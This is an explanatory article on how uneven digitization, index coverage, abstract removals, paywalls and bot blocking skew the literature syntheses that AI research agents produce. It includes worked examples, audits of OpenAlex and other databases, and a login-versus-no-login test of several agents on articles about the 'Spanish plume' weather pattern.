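# How uneven digitization skews AI-generated literature syntheses

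## How research agents find sources and where documents drop out

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, opens sources and writes a cited report with little human direction. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such systems, often under the name "deep research". People use them to produce syntheses, which draw a joint conclusion from many sources, as in a literature review or an evidence summary. An agent works with what it can reach over a network, and publishers, libraries and archives have put their holdings online very unevenly. A recent journal article usually exists online as text, while a ministry report from 1985 may exist only on paper. An agent's conclusions can therefore lean towards the documents that are easy to reach, rather than reflect all those that bear on the question.

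### From question to cited report

The agent's language model first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to three to five subagents, which search at the same time. Anthropic's engineers found that agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so they instructed the agents to begin with short, broad ones.

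The agent sends each query to a search tool, which looks through an index and returns a ranked list. An index is a database of records, such as PubMed for medicine or OpenAlex for scholarship in general. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes each item on the list as a title, a web address and a snippet of text. From these the agent picks what to open, and a second tool fetches the page's content. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, distinguishes two ways to search. An agent can query a database through a programming interface, which is fast and efficient, or it can operate a web browser much as a person would, which also reaches content that a page loads only when someone interacts with it.

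In the design of *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), several reader agents extract the information specified in the plan from the documents. An aggregator merges their extracts, removes duplicates and discards weak evidence. An orchestrating agent checks what is missing, and either issues new searches or passes the material to a writer. Commercial and open-source products increasingly follow this loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research.

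In Anthropic's system, a separate agent adds citations after the report is finished by matching its claims to the collected documents that support them. It can cite only what the earlier steps collected, so the reference list doesn't show which documents dropped out along the way. The Cognitive Psychologist, in *What you see is all there is*, compares the effect to survivorship bias, the error of judging from visible successes while the failures go unseen.

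### Six conditions a document must meet

A document can influence the report only if it meets six conditions:

1. It exists in digital form.
2. An index lists it.
3. It matches a query in the language the agent used.
4. The agent can open it.
5. A machine can read it.
6. The agent chooses it.

An invented example illustrates how a document can drop out at each stage. In 1988 a regional health office in Portugal printed 200 copies of an evaluation of a programme of nurse visits to new mothers' homes. The evaluation found no effect on infants' health. In 2026 a ministry in another country asks a research agent whether such visits help.

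For twenty years the evaluation existed only on paper in a few libraries, where no agent could retrieve it. Then a university library scanned its copy and put the file in an online repository.

The repository sends its records to a large index, so a search can return the evaluation. Without that record, the agent might have had no way to reach the file. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, reproduces one agent's standing instructions, which allow it to open only addresses that an earlier search returned and forbid it to guess or construct others.

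Suppose an article's record has a Portuguese title and no abstract. An agent's English queries miss it, and only a later query in Portuguese matches the title. Even a query in the right language may fail, because many indexes hold little of each document's text. *PubMed and Beyond* explains that PubMed compares a query with an article's title, abstract, authors, keywords and subject headings, so it does not return an article that contains the search phrase only in its body.

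The file is free, but the repository's server blocks automated requests, so the agent tries again through a browser and succeeds. Such obstacles are common on the open web. They accounted for 392 of the 4,666 steps that Yu and colleagues logged for one agent on a difficult browsing test.

The agent receives photographs of the pages. A tool that expects text returns nothing from them, but this agent has optical character recognition software, which turns pictures of letters into text, and it recovers most of the words.

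The agent selects sources twice, first when it picks which search results to open and again when it decides which extracts to include in the report. The Portuguese evaluation passes the first selection because a Portuguese query returns few competing results. In the second, it is compared with thirty journal articles, and the aggregator discards it as weak evidence from an unknown office. The report the ministry reads therefore omits the evaluation and its null result.

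Research agents' poor choices about what to read and when to stop searching are well documented. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agents consistently preferred pages built to rank high in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped to correct this. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small model, ended its search too early in 75 of 100 tasks on one test and relied on snippets without opening the page in 20 of 100 on another. Stronger models may well be more persistent, but they can still take these shortcuts.

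Research agents may also favour open access documents, which anyone can read free online. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of references produced by ten language models. Between 77.3% and 91.8% of the references that proved to be real were open access, compared with a typical 50 to 55% of published literature. The suggested reason is that open access text is the most plentiful in the models' training data. Some of the difference could also arise because the models tend to cite famous papers, which may have free copies more often. Their typical reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical work in the same fields.

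### How the losses combine

If 1,000 relevant documents already exist in digital form and 80% pass each of the five remaining conditions, 800 are left after the index, 640 after the query, then 512, 410, and finally 328. A 20% loss would look tolerable at any single step, but together the five steps remove about two thirds of the documents.

That multiplication assumes the conditions are independent, so that passing one makes a document neither more nor less likely to pass the next. Without independence, if 80% of all 1,000 documents pass each condition when it is measured separately, the share that passes all of them can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the same 200 documents fail every condition, and zero if each condition removes a different 200. To get the true figure, one has to measure each rate among the documents that passed the earlier steps, or directly count those that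 passed every step.

In practice, losses are correlated because one cause often produces several of them. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested agents on 102 known articles about a weather pattern. Most of the articles that the agents gained from a university library login were in journals on Wiley's platform. One of these journals, *Weather*, offers the body of its articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so an agent can fail to read an older article even after the login gives it access. Agents can also miss free articles. The American Meteorological Society opens its articles to everyone after a year, but its website blocked one agent's requests, and that agent found none of the society's 11 articles until it had the login.

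The language and country in which a study is published also affect whether an index lists it, whether an English query finds it and whether anyone can open it, so losses at these stages are linked. *Acceptance-Based and ACT-Informed Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescents*, a systematic review by human researchers, lists 15 reports whose full text the reviewers could not obtain, including Chinese and Persian records that might have been relevant. International databases list some regional journals by title or abstract without a dependable route to the full text, which may be available on regional platforms that the reviewers did not search.

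### Coverage gap and coverage bias

Coverage is the share of the relevant literature that a search reached. A coverage gap is a group of relevant documents that the search did not reach. Coverage bias is the error in a conclusion that arises when the missing documents differ from those reached. A gap can exist without any bias, and its size alone is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose that 100 studies have tested a treatment and the agent sides with the majority:

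- The agent reaches 40 studies, and 24 of them (60%) report a benefit. Of the 60 it misses, 36 (60%) do too, so the conclusion stands.
- The agent reaches 90 studies, and 46 of them (51%) report a benefit. None of the 10 it misses does, so the full count is 46 of 100 and the conclusion reverses.

Careful reviewers weight studies by size and quality instead of counting them, but missing documents can still skew their results. The error equals the missing share multiplied by the difference between the findings of the missing documents and those of the documents reached.

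Medical results that are not statistically significant tend to go under-reported, and a study's results can influence how fast it appears and in which language, according to *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, a historical essay in the James Lind Library. An agent that searches only in English may therefore miss more null results than positive ones. Publication fees may also skew what an agent finds. In some journals, authors pay a fee to make an article free to read. A small study of one rheumatology journal, summarized in the European Association of Science Editors' *E-publication bias* (2010), suggested that this makes industry-funded research more accessible than other research. If that holds more widely, an agent restricted to free articles would over-represent industry-funded research.

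### Readers and the full text on the net

This concern predates research agents. In October 2002 Reinhard Wentz, a British medical researcher, wrote to *The Lancet* about "full text on the Net" (FUTON) bias, the tendency to use articles whose full text is online and neglect the rest. Wentz thought the bias would affect staff and students with little search experience but not researchers used to comprehensive searches, according to the letter's text on the Japanese page *FUTONバイアス*. Wentz compared its possible effect on daily clinical practice to that of publication bias, the tendency of studies with unwelcome results to stay unpublished. Slides by Murali, Auethavekiat and colleagues, *Does FUTON & NAA Bias Impact Visibility of Cardiology Research?*, credit Wentz with a companion term, "no abstract available" (NAA) bias, for the tendency to pass over articles whose record shows no abstract.

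The same group at the Mayo Clinic looked for signs of both habits in citations. In *Impact of FUTON and NAA bias on visibility of research*, Murali, Murali and colleagues (2004) sorted 324 medical journals by what a reader could see online and compared their impact factors, which measure how often a journal's average article is cited. The mean was 3.24 for journals with full text online, 1.64 for those with abstracts only and 0.14 for those without abstracts. The gap may exist because better journals went online sooner. Among the 159 journals that existed both before and after the internet arrived, impact factors did not rise significantly more for those with full text online than for those with abstracts only (P = 0.17), although they did among the cardiology journals (P = 0.04).

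Later researchers turned to the open access citation advantage, the claim that articles collect more citations when they are free to read. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) lists rival explanations: authors may choose their best papers to make free, free papers may become available sooner and so start collecting citations sooner, or readers without subscriptions may add citations. To separate these, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, randomly assigned 1,619 physiology articles to open or subscription access. The open articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 24% fewer downloads of the abstract alone. *The state of OA* reports no citation advantage from the randomized method, but estimates of 8%, 19% and 40% from other designs. The 19% comes from Ottaviani (2016), in *The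 Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, who used articles that became free when a publisher's embargo ended, so authors did not choose which ones to make free. Articles of above-median quality gained more than the rest.

Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, reviewed 134 studies of whether open access articles are cited more. Of these, 64 found an advantage, 37 found none and 32 found one only in part of their sample. The reviewers judged just three studies to be at low risk of bias, and one of the three reached each of these results. Free access clearly changes what people open, but whether it changes what they cite is still disputed.

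Human readers have ways around a missing article. In a 2012 survey of UK academics, summarized in infoDOCKET's *Ithaka S+R, RLUK and Jisc Release UK Survey of Academics 2012* (2013), 49% said they would often like to use articles that their library did not hold, and 90% at least occasionally looked online for a free copy of such articles. Information Today reported that if this did not work, they gave up and looked for something else or considered an interlibrary loan. Some reviewers limit themselves to free articles on purpose. *Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms*, a systematic review on menopause, used only free English full texts so that any reader could check every figure, and its methods section acknowledges the drawback.

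An agent cannot visit a reading room or fill in a loan form, and unless someone gives it a login, it lacks the subscriptions that university readers use. The bias among Wentz's students was a habit that training could correct, but an agent often cannot get the sources at all, so its reports can be skewed even if the citation advantage among human readers turns out to be zero. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) acknowledges that the system it presents relies exclusively on open access literature and may miss about half of the relevant work, depending on the field.

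Some evidence, however, suggests that AI search can broaden what people find. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the documents they cited were about four and a half months younger on average. Users of Bing Chat, an early AI search tool, also found references with fewer citations. But these people could take a title from the AI and get the book themselves, which an agent writing its report alone cannot do.

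## Checking what the search index holds

AI tools for scholarly search depend on a few open databases. *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* (Webster, 2026) lists OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, PubMed and the preprint server arXiv. An index may lack an article altogether, or it may hold the title without an abstract, and then many queries will miss the article. Anyone who runs an agent or judges its report therefore needs to know which index the agent searched and what that index holds.

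### Where the records come from

Crossref is a non-profit organisation that registers DOIs, the permanent codes that identify articles online. A publisher that registers an article also deposits a description of it, with the title, authors, journal and date. The abstract is optional. Borrego and Urbano (2025) point out in *OpenAlex* that Crossref does not check or clean these deposits. They cite an investigation of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references registered for the articles did not appear in the articles themselves. Such errors and omissions pass into every database that builds on Crossref.

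OpenAlex, one of those databases, began in 2022 with the records of Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had discontinued. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists Crossref, PubMed, thousands of institutional repositories, journal web pages and more than 50 million open access PDFs among its current inputs. Software compares each incoming record with existing works, by DOI or by other details. A match adds information to the existing work, and a record without a match may create a new one. If a publisher deposits no abstract with Crossref, OpenAlex may still find one in PubMed or on the publisher's website. For legal reasons, OpenAlex distributes abstracts only as a list of words with their positions, from which a program can rebuild the text.

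Semantic Scholar, run by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, held 214 million papers in 2023. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) describes how Semantic Scholar links papers, authors and citations into one graph. Many papers have no field of study assigned because their records contain too little information, so a search restricted to one field can miss them. Semantic Scholar uses full text from open access articles and under agreements with publishers, but according to Webster much of its data still consists of titles and abstracts. Its programming interface, which agents use, may leave out an abstract for legal reasons even when the website displays it.

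The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed. Publishers send most of its records and abstracts directly to the library, so PubMed can hold an abstract that Crossref lacks.

### Searching records and searching full text

A search of records, such as PubMed's, misses an article that mentions the subject only in its body, while a full-text search can find it. Webster cites Jimmy Lin's experiment on biomedical articles, in which searching paragraph-sized passages of the full text consistently outperformed searching abstracts alone.

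Google Scholar indexes full text wherever it can. According to OpenAlex's *Search entities*, a query searches titles, abstracts and whatever full text the database has. OpenAlex gets its full text mainly from open access articles, so a query almost always has to match a paywalled article's title or abstract to find it.

Many agents also use meaning-based search, which can find an article that shares no words with the query. A model converts the text of each record into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search tool converts the query in the same way and returns the nearest records. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the document's vector d:

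cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. OpenAlex's *Find similar works* describes a search that represents about 217 million works as vectors of 1,024 numbers and ranks them by similarity to the query.

Some search tools of this kind leave out documents that have no abstract. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches patents to papers. The system makes no vector for a paper without an English abstract, so that paper cannot appear in the results for any query. This rule excluded 45.5% of all works in the May 2024 version of OpenAlex.

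Other builders make a vector from the title alone. In *Semantic (vector) search questions and clarifications needed*, a discussion among OpenAlex users, one participant reports finding a program in OpenAlex's public code that does this for about 197 million works. Whether a search finds a work then depends on how informative its title is. For example, a hypothetical article titled "Clearing the air" might report that children in Hebei villages had fewer asthma attacks after their families gave up coal stoves. If its vector were made from the abstract as well, it would lie close to that of a query on household heating and asthma. But the title alone could also belong to an essay about a political quarrel, so the article would probably rank far below the results that an agent opens.

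### The removal of abstracts

In November 2022 OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that were not open access. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) uses OpenAlex's public code to date the removal. In April 2023 Augustyn reported in a mailing-list thread, *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* (2023), that most papers in the publisher's journals, including those in *Nature*, had lost their abstracts. Casey Meyer, an OpenAlex developer, replied that copyright and licensing problems had forced the removal. OpenAlex had inherited most of these abstracts from Microsoft Academic Graph without an open licence, and it had been in direct contact with the publisher.

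Elsevier seems to have made a similar request two years later. In November 2024 OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Elsevier articles that are not open access. Until then it had held abstracts for 82% of the publisher's journal articles from 2022 to 2024. Kramer expected OpenAlex to lose about 1.1 million abstracts from those years and up to 11.5 million from all years. After the removal, coverage for Elsevier articles from 2022 to 2024 was 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space (2025), which summarizes a post by the librarian Aaron Tay. For Springer Nature, Kramer found 48% coverage in October 2024, nearly two years after its abstracts were removed. Articles with a free copy in a repository kept their abstracts.

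Semantic Scholar may have faced similar demands. In *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (Kramer, 2024), a mailing-list discussion, Tay described notices in Elicit and Undermind, two AI search tools that use Semantic Scholar's data, that the tool could not display an abstract because the content owner had asked it not to. Tay had seen such problems only with Springer and Elsevier.

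Neither publisher seems to have explained the removals in public. OpenAlex's users heard that the reason was copyright, which raises a real legal question because an abstract is both part of an author's text and a description of it. Tay attributes the removals to money, since publishers now see the value of abstracts for AI and negotiate licences for them. Webster adds that subscription publishers want to protect their revenue, that some sell their own AI search tools, and that many AI developers collect content with little control. Webster also thinks publishers and universities have legitimate concerns about attribution and authors' rights. Elsevier's page *Our commitment to content partners* does not discuss the removal, but it presents the company's AI products as supporting discovery while readers still go to publishers' own platforms for the full text.

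Kramer sees a danger that abstracts will become a commodity. In 2024 Elsevier announced an AI tool that uses abstracts heavily and sold another company the right to use and display abstracts from its journals. Kramer supports the Initiative for Open Abstracts, a campaign that asks publishers to deposit abstracts with Crossref for anyone to use. The share of current journal articles in Crossref with an open abstract rose from 21% at the campaign's launch in September 2020 to 52% in October 2024. OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of these articles in October 2024, just before the removal of Elsevier abstracts.

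A later count shows a much larger gap. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) started with 6.7 million English-language journal papers in OpenAlex, published between January 2021 and June 2025, and 41.29% had no abstract there. The two counts cover different sets of journals, so the removal may not explain the whole difference, but it happened between them and affected millions of papers. The researchers then looked up the missing abstracts in Web of Science, a subscription database. After dropping incomplete records, they had 5.2 million papers, at least 1.3 million more than had abstracts in OpenAlex.

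### Why an audit found abstracts for 99% of papers

Borrego and Urbano counted 271.3 million works in OpenAlex in November 2025, of which 107.3 million, or 40%, had no abstract. But *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (Czuma, 2026) looked up 4,000 biomedical papers and found abstracts for 99.4% in both OpenAlex and PubMed, and for 98.3% in Semantic Scholar.

Both results can be right because they describe different documents. Czuma randomly sampled 4,000 English-language research articles from 2024 in the open access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Research articles nearly always have abstracts, and the removals affected only closed articles. PubMed Central also supplies data to OpenAlex.

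The 40% covers works of every type, year and language, including millions of items that never had an abstract, such as tables of contents and library guides. Older works are also less likely to have abstracts in OpenAlex, which reports them for about 45% of works from before 2000 and over 60% of those from 2022. In a sample of 200 cybersecurity papers in *TopVenues* (2026), 81.5% had abstracts in Semantic Scholar and 80.5% in OpenAlex. None of these figures can replace a count for the topic being reviewed.

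Crossref had abstracts for only 75.4% of Czuma's papers, and the rate depended on the publisher:

| Publisher | Papers in the sample | With an abstract in Crossref |
|---|---|---|
| MDPI, Frontiers, Oxford University Press, PLOS and SAGE | 1,416 | 100% |
| Wiley | 218 | 99.1% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 117 | 96.6% |
| Springer Nature | 1,042 | 75.0% |
| Elsevier | 360 | 0% |
| American Chemical Society | 105 | 0% |

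Kramer reports that Springer Nature deposits abstracts only for articles under CC BY, the most permissive common licence, which probably explains its 75%. None of the 360 Elsevier papers had an abstract in Crossref, but OpenAlex must have had abstracts for at least 337 of them, since it lacked abstracts for only 23 of all 4,000 papers. An agent that used Crossref alone would have had only the titles of the Elsevier papers.

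A record marked as having an abstract may not contain a usable one. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex marks as having an abstract and found defective text in 12% of them. Some records held only the concluding sentence, others a citation, a website's navigation menu or a text that broke off at exactly 200 characters. The rate was about 20% for articles from before 2000 and 6.5% for those from 2020 onwards. Language models did most of the classification, but they agreed with human judgments on 96% of the 1,000 abstracts that people also assessed. The sample contained only articles with at least one citation, and the researchers expect higher rates among uncited and non-English works.

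### Chinese journals in OpenAlex

Abstracts matter only for articles that the index lists, and for some countries it lists a small minority. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, one of China's main journal databases. Of the 1,987 journals in the 2023 edition of *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*, a list that Peking University Library leads, OpenAlex had 734, or 37%. According to Wanfang, those journals had published 6.45 million articles, of which OpenAlex held about 1.55 million, or 24%. OpenAlex's share of the whole core literature is lower still, because the 24% leaves out the 1,253 journals it lacks. One of the researchers works for Wanfang, which sells access to its database, but the counts rest on identifiers that others can check.

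Coverage differs widely between disciplines:

| Discipline | Core journals in OpenAlex | Articles of those journals in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 31 of 44 (70%) | 72,604 of 218,508 (33%) |
| Medicine and health | 162 of 253 (64%) | 390,121 of 2,097,189 (19%) |
| Environmental and safety science | 12 of 29 (41%) | 20,830 of 99,771 (21%) |
| Economics | 47 of 156 (30%) | 50,457 of 266,955 (19%) |
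| Politics and law | 10 of 66 (15%) | 9,301 of 47,767 (19%) |
| Literature | 3 of 37 (8%) | 1,206 of 13,694 (9%) |

(The article percentages divide one total by the other. Zhang and colleagues average the rates of individual journals, so their figures differ slightly.) Checking whether a journal appears in the index isn't enough. OpenAlex, for example, has nearly two thirds of the medical journals but less than a fifth of their articles.

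Coverage also varies by publication year and is highest for articles from about 2000 to 2015, with a peak around 2010. More than 94% of the Chinese articles came from Microsoft Academic Graph, and OpenAlex has added few since that database closed in 2021. An agent looking for recent Chinese studies is therefore searching one of the least complete parts of the index.

Some articles are in the index but hard to find. Zhang and colleagues first collected articles by ISSN, the number that identifies a journal, then searched by DOI and found another 192,108. OpenAlex linked 79% of these to a journal without an ISSN and named no journal for 13%. For the other 8%, the ISSN seemed to be wrong. Even if all of these articles belonged to the 734 journals, coverage would rise only from 24% to 27%. But an agent that looks up a journal's articles by ISSN will miss them, and there may be more among articles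 without a DOI.

### A procedure, with an example

The check takes five steps:

1. Find the index in the product's documentation or in the agent's log of searches. If the agent uses only a general web search engine, its coverage is unknown, and it needs a scholarly index as well.
2. Check the field and the years. Count the index's records for the main journals, year by year, and compare them with the journals' own contents pages or a national database. In OpenAlex, also check whether the search includes the "expansion" collection, 192 million further records from repositories and DataCite, a registry of datasets and reports. A standard search leaves them out.
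3. Check the publishers. Group the results by publisher and count the records without an abstract, which OpenAlex can filter for. Crossref's Participation Reports, which Crossref's *Open abstracts* (2020) describes, give the share of each publisher's content that has an abstract in Crossref.
4. Check the countries through lists of journals rather than a country filter, which relies on authors' affiliations. Only 44% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex have a linked institution. Jahn (2025), in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, found affiliations for only about 6% of Elsevier's 2025 articles.
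5. Where coverage is thin, add an index that gets its records by a different route. Another database built on Crossref may repeat the same gap.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether replacing coal stoves with gas or electric heating in northern China reduced children's hospital admissions for respiratory illness. It asks an AI agent for studies published between 2013 and 2025. The agent's log shows that it searched only OpenAlex.

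The question falls between medicine and environmental science. OpenAlex includes 64% of the core Chinese medical journals and 19% of the articles in the journals it includes. If the missing journals published as much as the others, OpenAlex holds about 0.64 × 0.19 = 12% of the articles in all core Chinese medical journals. The same calculation for environmental science gives 0.41 × 0.21 = 9%. Most of the period falls after 2015, when coverage declines, so the shares for this question are probably lower.

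The agent's English queries returned 180 records, 70 of them from Elsevier journals. Of those 70, 58 had no abstract. The ministry's librarian looks up the 58 by DOI in PubMed, which supplies 20 abstracts. The other 38 articles are in environmental journals that PubMed does not cover, so the librarian gets their abstracts from Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database. The librarian also removes the agent's filter for Chinese institutions, which adds 25 records.

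For the Chinese journals, the librarian also searches Wanfang, in Chinese, and finds 150 relevant articles. The librarian then checks which of these the agent already has. Matching by DOI is unreliable, because only 27% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex have one, and the two databases sometimes hold different DOIs for the same article. Matching by title works better if the librarian compares both the Chinese and English versions, since OpenAlex often stores only a translation. Sixteen of the 150 are in OpenAlex, and the librarian gives the agent the other 134 to read.

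## Testing which documents the agent can open

After an agent finds an article's record, it still has to open the article. Suppose its searches return 100 relevant articles and its report draws on 30. Paywalls may have kept it out of the other 70, or it may never have tried to open them. A library subscription would help only if paywalls were the cause.

The agent's log usually shows whether the agent failed to open an article or never tried. It lists every search with its results and every page request with the server's reply. If an article appears in the results and no request for it follows, the agent did not try to open it. The finished report is a poor substitute. In a test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Google's Gemini Deep Research reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

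### Results that the agent saw but did not open

Agents leave many documents unopened even when they could open them. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions, each describing a single arXiv paper that the agent had to identify. It could search the records of 3.16 million papers and then look inside a paper for passages on a given point. Papers on arXiv are free, so paywalls played no part.

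When the agent used short keyword queries, the right paper appeared in its results for 476 questions (88%). It looked inside that paper for only 191 questions and answered 133 correctly. The agent often skipped the right paper even when it ranked high. For 175 questions the paper first appeared among the top five results, and for 83 of these (47%) the agent never looked inside it.

On 277 questions, the agent saw the right paper but did not open it, and answered wrongly. In 167 of these cases, it had reached a limit on the number of steps or the amount of text. In the other 110, it stopped without reaching either limit.

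Li and Zhao also told the agent to use each question, word for word, as its query. It then failed on 333 questions without seeing the right paper. With keyword queries, that number fell to 64, but failures where the agent saw the right paper and didn't open it rose from 67 to 277. Accuracy rose only from 18% to 25%.

Forcing the agent to read more did not help it answer more questions correctly. After each search, the agent had to look inside a paper before it could search again or answer. If it tried to skip this step, the software opened the highest-ranked unread paper for it. The agent made 27% more look-ups under this rule, but it reached the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191, and still answered 133 correctly. Only 22 of the 1,720 look-ups forced by the software were of the right paper.

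Li and Zhao ran each version once and could not confirm exactly which model answered their requests, so the small differences may be due to chance. The rates may also differ for syntheses, because an agent looking for one paper can reasonably skip most results, while a synthesis needs every relevant one. Even so, anyone who reads a log should count the unopened results before blaming paywalls.

### Telling the barriers apart

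If the agent did send a request, the log should show why it failed. Web servers attach a status code to every reply, such as 200 for success, 403 for a refusal or 429 for too many requests. But a server often sends a paywalled article's abstract page with the code 200, so an agent that relies on the code alone would record the article as read.

| What happened | What the log shows | How to confirm it |
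|---|---|---|
| The agent did not try | The article is among the results, but no request follows | Tell the agent to open it |
| Paywall | A page with an abstract and an offer to subscribe or buy | Open the address with a subscription |
| Required login | A form that asks for an account | Create an account, if it is free, or sign in through a library |
| The site refuses automated requests | A code such as 403 or 429, or a CAPTCHA (a test that the visitor is human) | Open the address in an ordinary browser without signing in |
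| The agent took an abstract page for the article | The code 200 and a few hundred words of text | Ask the agent to quote a sentence from the methods section |

An agent can also record barriers as it works. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose reader component goes through each page the agent selects. If a page blocks access to the information, the reader marks it as inaccessible and adds one of four tags: paywall, login required, download required or dynamic loading. Dynamic loading means that the content appears only after a browser runs the page's code.

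The reader infers the tag from wording such as "subscription required" rather than from the status code, because many pages that require a subscription return 200 with a short preview. VeriTrace separately logs CAPTCHAs, server errors, timeouts, and cases where the search established that the information does not exist or is not public.

The reader also rates each page's relevance from 1 to 5, based on whether the final report could cite the page's findings directly. A page that says a platform offers ten years of market data but doesn't show any can score at most 2. This keeps abstract pages and dataset advertisements from being counted as evidence.

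When VeriTrace can't open a page, it looks for a substitute, such as an open copy, a press release or an analyst's summary, and this can weaken the report. An open copy of the same article loses nothing, but a press release usually leaves out most of the methods and may oversell the result. A reader who sees a press release in the reference list should check the log for a paywalled article behind it.

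The agent can also be wrong about why it failed to find something. In a run on how the wealthiest governments invest, VeriTrace did not find what leads Japan's state pension fund to vote against a company's management. It attributed this to an "access barrier", but according to its notes, the information was deep in a PDF, past the agent's page limit. A higher limit might have solved the problem.

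### The "Spanish plume" test

Al Kalbani and colleagues measured the effect of access by running the same agents with and without a university login. They needed a topic whose literature they already knew, and one of them, David Schultz, had led a review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. His team had searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for that exact phrase and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Of these, 18 discuss the pattern in substance and 84 mention it in passing.

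In July and August 2026 the researchers gave five tools the same prompt, in which they named the four sources, asked for as many articles as possible and required evidence that the phrase appears in each. They counted an article only if it was listed in the tool's report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Gemini Deep Research found 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together the five tools found 57 of the 102. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

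The results varied widely by journal, even within one publisher. Among Wiley's journals, the tools found all six articles in the *International Journal of Climatology*, 13 of 35 in *Weather* and none of three in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres*. Scanned pages explain part of the shortfall in *Weather*, where the tools missed 9 of the 11 articles from before 2005, but they also missed 13 of the 24 later ones.

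The number of results also depended on the database. Web of Science, which searches only records, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. Neither was fully open to the coding agents. Web of Science requires a subscription, and Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and interrupted Claude Code after 15 results.

Codex and Claude Code run on the user's own computer and can use a browser in which the user has signed in. The researchers ran each of them twice with an identical prompt, once with cookies cleared and no login, and once after signing in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions:

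| Articles in the set | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| 18 from before 2000 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 57 from 2000 to 2019 | 21 | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| 27 from 2020 to 2023 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 25 |
| 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| 40 from other publishers | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |

(Al Kalbani and colleagues give percentages for the oldest and newest periods. The counts by period follow from those, and the rows for 2000 to 2019 and for other publishers are what remains.)

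Without a login, Codex found almost three times as many articles as Claude Code. With one, they found nearly the same number, which suggests that the first gap had more to do with what each agent could reach than with how well it searched. In the clearest example, the American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code, while Codex found 8 of the society's 11 articles there without a login.

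The login gave the agents subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked them, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from each. Someone who buys a subscription to get past paywalls may find that part of the problem was a block on automated requests. Even with the login, Codex missed 20 articles and Claude Code missed 23, including 11 of the 18 from before 2000.

The test covered one topic, with one run per tool in each condition. The researchers did not measure how much identical runs differ, although chance is unlikely to explain gains of 40 and 64 articles. The comparison of the five tools is weaker evidence because their login and browser settings differed. Full-text access is also unusually important for this topic, because most of the articles use the phrase only in passing. For many ordinary questions, the title or abstract is enough to identify a relevant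 article.

### The "missing middle"

The test also bears on a claim by Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine about which years AI-written reviews leave out. Academica's *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research* summarizes their argument in the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) as follows. AI tools cannot access many papers from the 1990s to the early 2020s, so the tools' reviews do not show how a field developed in those years. Poe and Dryer blame publishers' paywalls. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe such reviews as citing a few foundational articles from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onwards, with little in between.

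The five tools together found 2 of the 4 articles from before 1995, 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%) and 21 of the 27 from 2020 onwards (78%). The two early articles they found were the 1968 article that first described the mechanism and the 1986 article that made the name popular. This fits the claim, but four early articles are too few to show a pattern. The set also ends in 2023, which is too early to test whether the tools favour the newest work as strongly as Poe and Dryer think.

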